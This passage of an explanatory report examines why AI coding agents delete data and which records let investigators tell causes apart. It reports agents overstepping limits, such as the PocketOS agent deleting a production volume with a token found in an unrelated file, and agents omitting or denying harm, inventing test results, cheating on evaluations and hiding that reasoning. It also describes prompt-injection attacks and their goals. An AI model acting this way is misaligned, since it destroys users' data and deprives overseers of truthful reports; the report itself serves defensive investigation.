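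AWS found that the code had reached users but couldn't run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing on their systems. According to SC Media, the attacker claimed to have made it defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. Both accounts could be true. If AWS is right, anyone who lost files while using version 1.84.0 lost them for another reason, even though the extension contained an instruction to delete files.

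If the code had worked, the usual search for an injected instruction could have missed it, because the instruction came with the agent's own software and not in a web page or bug report. One sign would have been similar losses among users who had only the update in common. Rerunning the task with the previous version would help test whether the update was the cause. The remedy is also different, because screening outside text does little good when the attacker controls the program that does the screening. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the compromised version and told users to update.

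The jqwik order, by contrast, was an injected instruction that reached the agent through a tool's output. The agent's own software was unchanged. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) points out that nobody stole credentials or broke into anything, because the maintainer wrote the text on purpose.

Packages like this are more dangerous than a stray web page because an agent that installs one at the user's request has good reason to follow its installation steps. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, malicious or altered components caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, depending on the model, while text from untrusted sources caused harm in 0% to 28%. The comparison overstates how often the models follow planted instructions, though, because some of the components do harm as soon as the agent calls them.

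### How likely an attack is when data is missing

Judging by the collected incidents, few agents delete data because of an attack. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents from real use, of which 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections, as this kind of attack is usually called. Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 incidents. Even if both injections destroyed data, they would account for about 6% of those losses.

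These numbers are too small to support a precise estimate. When a model relabelled the 72 incidents, six of its labels for whether there was an attacker differed from the originals, which is three times the number of injections.

Security news gives a different impression because researchers mostly publish attacks they have demonstrated themselves. Of the 89 demonstrated attacks in the same catalogue, 76 were prompt injection. Zhong and colleagues found injection among the causes in 21 of their 290 reports, compared with 130 in which the model took a wrong action. Their collection also includes demonstrations, and the effects they mention for injection are leaked secrets and lasting access to the machine, not deleted files.

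*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 real-world attacks that harmed someone and 87 harmful failures without an attacker. The registry covers every kind of harm, and it includes attacks on AI systems as well as actions that agents took. Real attacks are therefore common among publicised AI incidents, but they could still be rare among deletions. Kumar and colleagues also warn against treating the counts as failure rates.

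### What attackers ask for

Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, along with two million READMEs, for hidden text addressed to AI. They found 47 attacks. Of the 43 in issues and pull requests, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to get the agent to do a side job and eight tried to forge the agent's verdict on an issue or a code change. One account posted eleven of those 16 to get agents to promote its projects. The other four attacks were in READMEs and contained two different instructions, one to train a model and the other to buy a cryptocurrency token.

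Deletion is not among the goals the study reports, and none of its examples includes an instruction to delete data, though the label "side job" is broad enough to cover one. The absence makes sense because most attackers gain nothing from emptying someone else's database, whereas they can use a stolen password. More than half of the 43 attacks also targeted agents that projects use to sort issues, review code or run automated builds, so a developer tidying files on a laptop is a less likely victim.

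Some websites do contain orders to delete data. In April 2026, Google reported finding sites with text telling an agent to delete all the files on the user's machine. It judged the example it published unlikely to work and thought that most of the people behind these sites were experimenting or playing pranks. It also reported that malicious injections of all kinds had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, also describes pages that order agents to destroy data. These scans don't show whether any agent obeyed.

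### Attacks that nobody detects

A low count could mean only that hidden attacks go unnoticed. Users can't report text they never saw, so someone labelling their reports might put a deletion caused by injected text under "wrong target". The searches also miss attacks. Nakibly and Babo call their counts lower bounds because they looked only for hidden text and had only a partial sample of comments. They couldn't have found the jqwik order, which appeared in a program's output. Google's scan left out most social media and may have missed unusual wording.

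The objection is stronger for theft than for deletion. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell from a report when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately. The 8% who never noticed were typically victims of silent password theft. Someone who finds a database missing will at least investigate, although they may still settle on the wrong cause. The people behind the planted instructions in the jqwik and Amazon Q cases also wanted to make a point, and both explained themselves publicly, which a saboteur with a private grudge would have no reason to do.

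Injection could be the leading explanation only if a very large share of cases had gone undetected. If nine out of every ten injections among the catalogue's 72 real-use incidents had gone unlabelled, the true number would be 20, or 28%. That would be too many to ignore, but most of the incidents would still have another cause.

The likelihood of injection depends on what the agent had read. An agent that only sorted a user's own photographs may have read no outside text, which would rule out injection. If it had read public bug reports or installed a new package, an investigator should search its input for planted instructions, even though an attack is unlikely. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 GitHub attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. Attackers had deleted most of the others, so a log of what the agent read is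 more reliable evidence than the page itself.

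## The deployment, and not the agent, is the main cause

One can argue that the main cause of the data loss is the deployment, meaning the permissions, credentials, databases, confirmation steps and backups that people set up around the model. Anyone who deploys a language model knows in advance that it will make mistakes. If a single mistake can destroy the only copy of a company's data, the company will probably lose that data sooner or later. On this view, it hardly matters whether the agent issued the harmful command because it read its instructions broadly, held a false belief or followed an injected instruction.

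Companies already think this way about hardware. When a disk failure destroys a company's accounts, people want to know why the accounts were on only one disk. Learning why that disk failed isn't enough, because disks fail all the time.

Several of the losses already described fit this view. Replit's agent could wipe live records because the app used the same database for development and the published site. Grigorev had switched off his agent's permission checks, and the snapshots he relied on as backups disappeared along with the database. If these systems had been set up better, the same mistakes would have destroyed only replaceable data.

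Experiments also give the view some support. Wang and colleagues ran five models through 108 rebuilt incidents. Differences between the incidents explained 75% of the variance in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained 2%. But the 2% shows only that the five models behaved alike, and a weakness they all share could still cause much of the harm. The 75% also includes differences between the tasks, which aren't part of the deployment.

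### A causal chain from accident investigation

Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to sort the causes of an accident into four levels. The unsafe act, such as a pilot's slip at the controls, is nearest to the crash. Behind it are the preconditions for that act, such as poor visibility, then unsafe supervision, such as a badly planned flight, and finally the way the organisation runs. An investigator who stops at the pilot's slip may miss other causes that the airline can change.

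Ezell and colleagues adapted this idea to AI agents, with three kinds of factor instead of four levels:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the model's training data, the feedback and methods that shaped it, its standing instructions and much of the harness.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use. They include how clear the task is, what information the agent can get and which tools it has. An agent with more access than its task needs is an example.
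- **Cognitive errors** are the agent's own failures, from missing an input to carrying out a step badly. They are nearest to the incident, but they arise because of the system and contextual factors.

In one of the paper's examples, from 2024, Buck Shlegeris asked his agent to connect to a computer on his network and then walked away. The agent made changes to the system that left the computer unusable. He had only asked it to connect, so making changes looks like a decision-making error. The contextual factors would include access that allowed such changes, and a possible system factor is a harness that kept running commands while nobody was watching.

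The framework partly supports the deployment view, because it treats the agent's error as the end of a chain of causes. But it doesn't make the deployment the main cause. The model's training is also at the start of the chain, and a company that only uses the model can't change it. The framework also doesn't rank the factors. Ezell and colleagues use it to generate hypotheses, and where a factor could belong to two categories, they recommend choosing the one that best helps to find a remedy. Their list of factors also leaves out backups, which largely determine how much the owner loses, though they don't affect whether an agent deletes something.

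### Why a permission isn't the whole explanation

An agent's permissions explain how it was able to do harm, such as deleting a database, but not why it chose to do so instead of asking a question. The agent usually had the same permissions the day before, when it did no harm.

Defenders of the deployment view can reply that some harmful acts need no special explanation. In the rebuilt Replit incident, a careful programmer would also have run the project's tests, which were harmful only because the database was shared. This reply is much weaker when the agent deletes something nobody asked it to delete.

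A second reply is that rare mistakes become likely over many sessions. Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake in one session out of 10,000, and a company runs 20,000 sessions a year. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000, or about 86%. If the model made a tenth as many mistakes, the chance would be about 18%. Giving the agent a credential that can't delete production data would bring the risk of deletion through that credential close to zero with either model.

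The calculation shows why a company should fix its permissions first rather than wait for a better model. But the better model also prevented most of the losses, so the model's mistake wasn't necessarily a lesser cause just because permissions are easier to fix.

Some restrictions also work better than others. Wang and colleagues tested defences from the incident reports and from vendors' fixes. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, harm occurred in none of 135 sessions with five models. With checks in the tools, such as spending caps and credentials with limited powers, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions. The researchers then wrote variants that performed the same action in a different form, and harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions. They did not test confirmation against these variants. With confirmation, GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks (7 of 27, compared with 94 of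 234 without any defence), but the other four models finished a larger share.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

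The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, the test copy of the service. It came across a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do that it needed an API token, a credential that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task.

Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains. But according to Crane, all of Railway's tokens had full permissions, and nothing warned him that this one could delete production data. The agent sent a single request naming the volume, and Railway deleted it in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the production database and its backups, since Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself. The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old.

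The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

#### Railway's account

On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the API had always carried out any request with a valid token, because automated scripts depend on that. It handled the agent's request as it would have handled a script's. Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, an older route, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, Tom's Hardware interprets the post as admitting some culpability.

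The hazard existed before the agent encountered it. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asks for any restore point from before the evening of 13 April. A Railway employee replies that API deletions bypass the recovery window and, quoting documentation, that they are permanent. Railway could have known from such cases that one request might destroy a customer's data, whether a person, a script or an agent sent it.

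Railway and Crane emphasise different facts about the token. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes a long-lived, account-wide token that the agent found on a developer's machine. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another forum thread, one participant says customers should be fine as long as they don't keep a production key in a random file.

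Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. If Crane's account is right, nobody knowingly made that decision, and the agent got access by finding a file.

Accounts of the recovery conflict. Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. According to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, Railway's chief executive restored the data on Sunday evening, but a three-month gap remained. That gap matches the situation Crane described on Saturday, before Railway's recovery, so the article may have included an outdated detail.

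#### Cursor's position

The Deep Dive reported that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had issued a public statement. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop tool calls from altering or destroying production environments. He also quotes a Cursor team member who acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode in December 2025. Plan Mode is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves. The bug is evidence that Cursor's protections had failed before, but it doesn't show what failed at PocketOS.

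#### Which diagnosis fits

The agent later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which Crane called a confession. If so, it acted on a false belief about the system's state. If that belief had been true, the deletion might still have been a poor way to fix a credential, but it would have destroyed only test data.

The agent also broke its rule never to guess. This may not be a case of a disregarded prohibition, because an agent can follow such a rule only if it recognises that it is guessing. If it mistook its belief about staging for a fact, that false belief also explains why it broke the rule. Another rule forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The wording of that rule doesn't cover a request to a hosting company, though its purpose clearly does.

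A broad reading of the request is harder to assess because Crane doesn't quote it. If someone had asked the agent to get staging working by whatever means necessary, that request could cover deleting a staging volume. Crane says the agent decided to delete the volume entirely on its own initiative.

Tool error is an unlikely cause, since the request deleted the volume it named. Nothing in Crane's account suggests planted instructions either. Several possible causes in the agent remain, along with the faults in the deployment. One way to compare them is to change one thing at a time.

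| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent checks which services use the volume | No deletion, provided the answer mentions production |
| The agent asks before deleting anything | No deletion, unless the user approves it |
| The token works only for domains | Railway refuses the request |
| The API asks for the volume's name | Perhaps no difference, because an agent can supply a name |
| The API waits 48 hours before deleting | The service may go down, but the data is recoverable |
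| A recent backup exists elsewhere | The service goes down, and the company loses only recent data |

Either a more careful agent or a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, so this alone doesn't show whether the agent or the deployment was the main cause. The deployment better explains why one deletion threatened three months of bookings, because a recent backup stored elsewhere would have limited the damage even if the agent had made the same mistake.

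Crane calls the incident a failure of Cursor, of Railway and of the backup design, and he leaves the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. He goes too far when he says that the two vendors' failures made the loss inevitable, because the token already had those permissions before that Friday and the volume had not been deleted.

### Kiro and the Swedish television series

Amazon and the press gave different explanations for a 2025 incident involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. A PC Gamer headline that Wang and colleagues cite mentions reports that an AI coding tool caused an outage of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, by deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the same headline, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls", which would mean that whoever set up the access made the mistake. Amazon titled its own article *AI coding bot didn't take down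 AWS, Amazon confirms*.

Both explanations could be true. The agent may have decided to delete the environment, and the access settings may have let it do so. Amazon denies in its title that the agent took down AWS, but that is a separate question from whether the agent deleted an environment. Amazon sells the agent, so it has an interest in blaming the settings, though that doesn't make its explanation wrong.

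Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, and GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment in 30 sessions. That result isn't good evidence for Amazon's explanation. The researchers say public reports describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so anyone rebuilding the incident has to guess the rest. If the agent mistook a live environment for a disposable one, deleting and recreating it could have looked like a routine repair. The tool outputs before the deletion would show whether the agent had reason to think the environment was disposable.

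In the Swedish television case, a headline blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. "Human error" could mean that a person deleted the files, and then the incident isn't evidence about agents. It could also mean that somebody gave an agent too much access or approved a deletion it proposed without reading the request, which would make the case similar to Kiro.

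### Why three collections put different causes first

The three large collections of incidents seem to disagree about whether the agent or its surroundings matter more.

| Collection | What the labelers recorded | Most common labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Every cause that applied | Harness 218, model 168, user 105 (of 290) | No score in the description of the method |
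| Wang and colleagues | The one cause closest to the agent's decision | Wrong target 23, unchecked authority 21 (of 72 in real use) | κ = 0.70 for root cause when a model relabelled the 72 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Every type of failure that applied | Constraint violation 221, destructive operations 134 (of 547) | κ = 0.93 and 1.00 on samples of 30 and 39 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much two labelers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

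#### Zhong and colleagues

The figures for the harness, the model and the user add up to 491, but there are only 290 reports. At least 96 reports must name both the model and the harness, so a single report can count both for and against the deployment view.

The harness figure is also high because so much counts as a harness cause. It includes 147 reports of failed guardrails. In 77 of these, the restrictions on the agent's built-in tools didn't apply to shell commands, so an agent that was refused permission to delete a file with a built-in tool could delete it with a shell command. Rigid policies contributed to 130 reports, at least 59 of which also involved a guardrail failure. These policies were either too loose to prevent harm or so strict that they blocked work and pushed users to get around them. Any harmful act has got past whatever guardrails were in place, so almost any loss can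 easily be given a harness cause.

Nearly half of the 290 reports also describe a weakness or a demonstrated attack rather than confirmed harm. A reported hole in a sandbox is a fault in the harness even if no model has made a mistake. The figure of 218 therefore doesn't show that harnesses caused more deletions than models did.

The category of user causes is narrower than its name suggests. Of the 105 reports, 80 involve actions the user had allowed to run without approval, and 31 involve approval prompts that didn't make the action's effect clear. The study covers only files on the user's own machine, so it doesn't measure how often companies share databases or keep backups with the data.

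#### Wang and colleagues

Allowing only one cause per incident produces the opposite bias. "Unchecked authority" means that the agent did roughly what it was asked but took a serious step that a human process would have limited or held for approval. The labelers could use it only when no other cause fitted. They labeled Grigorev's loss "wrong target", even though he had switched off the permission checks. A missing limit or confirmation therefore probably contributed to more incidents than the 21 labeled "unchecked authority".

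The catalogue's figures also leave out incidents caused by a vendor's own infrastructure. Unchecked authority ranked second even though the rules count against it. That ranking is better evidence for the deployment view than the larger harness figure from Zhong and colleagues.

#### Al Hasan and Biswas

Constraint violation is the most common label here partly because it describes what the agent did, not why. An agent could receive this label whether the rule it broke was still in its context or had been removed by compaction. The label "destructive operations" also describes the act. Al Hasan and Biswas coded contributing factors separately, so 221 is the number of broken constraints, not the number of deletions caused by disregarding a rule.

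They also removed setup errors before counting. That made sense for a study of how agents fail, but it probably excluded some losses in which the deployment was most clearly at fault. The collection can't show whether the deployment matters more than the agent.

#### How reliable the labels are

The order of the top two causes in Wang and colleagues' catalogue is uncertain. Only two incidents separate wrong target from unchecked authority, and the team's relabelling gave a different root cause for 17 of the 72 incidents. For the two models that assigned the original labels, κ ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 depending on what they were labelling, and they disagreed about at least one label in 134 incidents. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with every final root cause, but accepting a reasonable label is easier than arriving at it independently.

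Al Hasan and Biswas report higher agreement scores, but their annotators had practised together on 100 issues and mostly labelled visible behaviour. Two people who read that an agent edited a forbidden file will usually agree that it broke a constraint. They are more likely to disagree about why, as the experts in Tang and colleagues' study of developers' complaints often did.

### Choosing one label among several causes

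Better records would help with uncertain labels, but some failures would still have more than one cause. Wang and colleagues tested which changes at the harmful step would at least halve the harm. They found such a change in 118 of 208 harmful sessions, and in 62 of those 118, two or more different changes would each have been enough on their own. A single-cause label would leave out something important in more than half of the sessions they could explain.

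*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and that several classification schemes can be useful because they answer different questions. A model's developer needs to know that the model acted on a guess, since better training might prevent that. A hosting company needs to know that its tokens were too powerful. If both had to use one label for the PocketOS incident, at least one of them would miss the fault it could fix.

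A single label is still useful for counting incidents if everyone applies the same rule. For an individual incident, an investigator can list every cause and state how certain each one is. Sidhu and colleagues' Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme marks each label as "known" or "potential". For PocketOS, the token's power to delete volumes and the backups' location would be known causes. The agent's belief that it was deleting only test data would be a potential cause, because the evidence for it comes from what the agent wrote after the loss.

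## Records needed to tell the causes apart

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to "clean up the old exports". The firm's `exports` folder holds 1,200 invoice files from 2025 that the accountant still needs, and a subfolder called `replaced` with earlier versions that nobody needs. A few minutes later the whole folder is gone, and the agent reports, "I've cleaned up the old exports." Any of the five causes could lead to this loss, and all would look the same to the bookkeeper.

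### Five histories of one loss

If the agent read the request too broadly, it listed the folder, saw that the files were from last year and took the request to cover all of them, when the bookkeeper had meant only the subfolder. This cause can be told apart from the others by the agent's reasoning before the command, which includes the line "Everything here is from 2025, so I can delete the folder."

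In the case of a false state belief, the agent understood that the bookkeeper wanted to delete exports the firm had already copied to its archive. It relied on a note from March that described the copying as complete, but a colleague had emptied the archive in June. The agent's input contains the dated note, and a listing of the archive from just before the deletion shows no files.

A tool error could destroy the `exports` folder even if the agent had picked the right subfolder. The agent stored the name `replaced` in the variable `OLD` during one tool call and used the variable in the next, but the harness had started a new shell in between, which left the variable empty. The command log contains `rm -r "exports/$OLD"`, and the file log lists deletions outside `replaced`.

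In the disregarded-prohibition case, the firm's standing instructions included "Never delete anything from exports without asking", and the agent deleted the folder without asking. Finding that sentence in the exact input the model received when it produced the command would identify this as the cause.

An agent might open a supplier's spreadsheet to check the file's date and read a cell containing an injected instruction for AI assistants to delete the folder. The tool output would include the cell's text, and a source label would show that it came from the supplier.

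The command is `rm -r exports` in every history except the tool error, so someone who recovered only the command could identify the tool error but couldn't tell the other causes apart. The file log lists the same deleted files in every history, so it helps only when compared with the agent's plan.

### Which records bear on which cause

In this table, "key" marks a record that can do much to confirm or exclude a cause, and "helps" marks one that is useful mainly alongside other records.

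| Record | Broad reading | False state belief | Tool error | Disregarded prohibition | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model input at the harmful step | Helps | Key | Helps | Key | Key |
| Visible reasoning before the act | Key | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Command, exit code and full output | Helps | Helps | Key | – | Helps |
| File or database log | – | – | Key | – | – |
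| Source of each piece of text | – | Helps | – | Helps | Key |
| Permissions and approvals | Helps | – | – | Helps | – |
| Model, harness and tool versions | – | – | Helps | – | Helps |
| System state before and after | Helps | Key | Helps | – | – |

Ezell and colleagues made a similar table, which matches records to their three kinds of factor. It treats the user's prompts and outside information as relevant only to contextual factors, harness logs as relevant only to system factors, and the model's reasoning and actions as relevant to all three. The table is a good checklist of what to keep, but it is too coarse to separate the five causes, because a broad reading and a false state belief would both count as cognitive errors.

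### The model's input and its sources

The exact input is the only record of what the model had available when it chose the harmful command. The harness rebuilds the input at every step, so a copy from the start of the session isn't enough. A useful log includes the system prompt, the user's messages, the tool outputs as the model received them, and each compaction summary together with the text it replaced. An agent can contain several models, such as one that writes actions and another that checks them. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component.

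A model may disregard a warning in its input. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent caused the harm after reading a tool output that showed the hazard, such as a list of zero-byte files.

Each piece of text in the input also needs a label showing where it came from and when the agent read it. Distinguishing only user messages from tool outputs is not enough, because the March note and the supplier's spreadsheet would both be tool outputs. The file's name, author and date let an investigator see that the first is a colleague's outdated note and the second contains an outsider's instruction.

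### Commands and file changes

A command log should contain the literal text of each command the harness ran, the folder it ran in and the value of every variable. Without the value of `OLD`, nobody can tell which folder `rm -r "exports/$OLD"` deleted. The log should also contain the exit code and both the full output and the version the harness passed to the model. Comparing the two versions shows whether the harness left out an error or the agent overlooked it.

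YoloFS, a filesystem Zhong and colleagues built to hold back an agent's changes, records every file change in an append-only journal. It uses one type of entry for creating or changing a file, another for deleting one and a third for renaming one. Each entry also records what was at that path beforehand, so an investigator can distinguish a new file from an overwritten one. By default, YoloFS adds a marker after every command. In the bookkeeper's case, the 1,200 deletions would all fall between two markers, which would tie them to a single command.

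The journal also lists each file access that YoloFS blocked or asked the user about, and every change to the access rules. The agent can undo a mistake by returning to an earlier snapshot, but the journal keeps the abandoned steps. If the user aborts the session, YoloFS leaves the original files untouched but clears the journal and the stored versions of changed files, so anyone who wants to know what happened should copy both first.

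This kind of log shows which command changed which files, but not why the agent issued it. It also leaves out reads that the rules allow, so it can't show whether the agent had opened the supplier's spreadsheet. It covers only the local machine, so a remote database needs its own audit log, which typically records each statement and the account that sent it. If the agent works under the user's account, that log can't distinguish the agent's statements from the user's. An agent with its own credentials is easier to investigate and to restrict. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording how an agent got access to each tool, which would have been useful at PocketOS, where the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

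### Approvals, versions and system state

An approval log shows whether someone agreed to the deletion. If the bookkeeper had clicked "allow" on a prompt that named the whole folder, the agent would have broken no rule about asking. But the log should include the full text of the prompt, because a click can cover more than the user realised. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt in which Codex asked permission to change one word in one file. The prompt showed a script of several commands and included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A log entry of "allowed" wouldn't show whether the user had approved that one edit or every later edit of the same kind.

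Knowing the model and system version rarely identifies the cause of a single loss, but it can link similar losses among several users to one update. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact model and system version, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies between runs. They also want developers to log changes to training data, training methods and harness code. The harness may switch models during a session, as it reportedly did before Guillemot's loss, so the session log should name the model used at each step.

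A listing of the system from before the deletion can be used to check whether the agent's beliefs were true. In the bookkeeper's case, it would show that the archive was empty. A listing from afterwards shows what is missing. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues determine harm with code that inspects the final files, database rows and sent mail, and they disregard the agent's report. File names and sizes may not be enough. Some placeholders in their rebuilt incidents even had the right checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that people use to confirm that a copy is complete.

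### What the agent writes after the loss

Users who find their files missing usually ask the agent why it deleted them. The model has no stored memory of the decision, so it generates an answer from the text of the session, part of which compaction may have removed. The answer is therefore a new interpretation of the transcript, and it can be correct in the same way that an outside reader's guess can.

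The wording of a question can influence the agent's answer. "Why did you ignore my rule?" implies that the agent had the rule, and an agent that had lost it through compaction may still apologise for ignoring it. Replit's agent was answering questions like this when it said it had panicked.

Agents often fail to report the harm they cause. Wang and colleagues found that the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%) and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna (37%). Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in public reports. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and made false claims in 11%, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps.

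These figures don't measure how often agents conceal harm on purpose. An agent whose test run emptied a table without printing anything may not have known about the loss. The figures also don't measure how often an agent that admits the harm gives the right cause. An agent can admit that it deleted the `exports` folder but blame carelessness when the actual cause was an empty variable.

A second model's explanation of the transcript may be unreliable. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) describes an experiment in which a program adjusted electricity generation using data on German demand, and a language model explained each adjustment in one sentence. For each model, the researchers picked 20 adjustments that went in the wrong direction when the program's planner had rated a better one. GPT-4o,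 Claude 3 Opus and Gemini justified these adjustments 80% to 95% of the time. When the researchers fed the program false demand readings, none of the 30 explanations mentioned a problem.

The model was asked why the program had chosen the action, which presupposed a good reason, and was told to leave out the mathematics. This prompt explains part of the result, so Raval and colleagues treat the rates as upper bounds. The models were also old by 2026 and were explaining another program's actions, not their own, so the experiment is better evidence about loaded questions than about coding agents. An investigator who uses a model to read a transcript should ask it which lines support or contradict each of the five causes, and then check those lines.

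An agent's explanation is still useful as a lead, because investigators can check any command or file it names against the logs. At PocketOS, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Its input before the deletion would show what information it had to support that guess.

### Reasoning written before the act

Reasoning that the model wrote before the command is better evidence of why it ran the command than an explanation written afterward. The earlier reasoning was written before there was an outcome or an accusation to influence it. It was also part of the text from which the model generated the command, so it could influence the command.

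An agent's written reasoning can leave out factors that affected its actions. Turpin and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Raval and colleagues, changed models' inputs in ways that affected their answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention the changes. Ezell and colleagues accept that this limits the use of reasoning to find causes.

Training can make a model more likely to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests, and then did so. An investigator would have found that reasoning excellent evidence. But when the researchers penalised models during training for such thoughts, the models could learn to hide them while continuing to misbehave. An investigator's trust in clean-looking reasoning should therefore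 depend partly on whether the developer trained the model to produce it, which is a good reason to keep the training records.

An agent's reasoning may reveal little about a hazard. In the 164 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent never named the hazard in its own text before acting. In 15 of them, it quoted the evidence for the hazard without treating it as a risk. This suggests that the agents hadn't recognised the danger, rather than that they weighed it and went ahead. It isn't proof, because a model that took the hazard into account without writing about it would leave the same transcript. The language model that judged the sessions could also have missed an indirect mention.

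An explicit statement from the agent is better evidence than silence. If the agent wrote "these files are still in use, but the user wants the folder empty" before deleting them, a false belief about whether anyone needed the files is very unlikely. If it wrote nothing about their use, several causes remain possible. But the sentence "Everything here is from 2025, so I can delete the folder" doesn't prove a broad reading by itself. An agent could have written it after reading the supplier's cell, so the investigator still has to check the input for planted text.

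### Why the records are often missing

The user may never have had access to the agent's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues list it among the records that developers hold but users and outside researchers usually lack. A product may show only a summary, which can be mistaken for the reasoning itself.

Other records disappear along with the data. If the harness stores its transcripts in the home directory, a command that deletes the home directory deletes the transcripts too. Git is a weak substitute for a log, as Zhong and colleagues point out, because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete or overwrite. It also doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the large or sensitive ones. Sending the logs to a separate machine, under an account the agent can't use, avoids both problems.

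Records on the vendor's servers survive the agent's deletion, but the vendor may delete them later. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Thirty days is enough for a user who notices the loss at once, but in 10% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed, it was only later. Ezell and colleagues suggest extending the retention period when an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer from the start when an agent handles something risky, such as purchases.

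Keeping records longer makes the privacy problem worse. A mail-sorting agent's full input includes the mail, and a coding agent's input may include passwords and customer records. Ezell and colleagues propose that public incident reports contain redacted logs and that developers keep complete ones for investigators. That is sensible, but redaction needs care because a blacked-out private email could be the one with the planted instruction. Replacing names with codes doesn't fully protect people, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

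Even when the records exist, few become public. Incident reports usually leave out what led up to the harmful command, as in the Kiro case. Wang and colleagues found that the reports also seldom specify the model version, system prompt or harness. The missing details include most of the records needed to tell a broad reading of the instructions from a false belief about the system's state. An investigator also needs these details to rerun the decision from a saved transcript.

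### Logging standards and reporting duties in late 2026

No common standard sets out which of these records an agent's maker must keep. A 2026 survey of the field by Sidhu and colleagues calls the lack of standardised monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

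The AI Act's logging rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in critical infrastructure, hiring or law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specifically require the model's exact input, its reasoning or its compaction summaries. Data-protection law also applies, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, so a company can't simply keep everything. The logging rules don't apply yet. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

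Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else.

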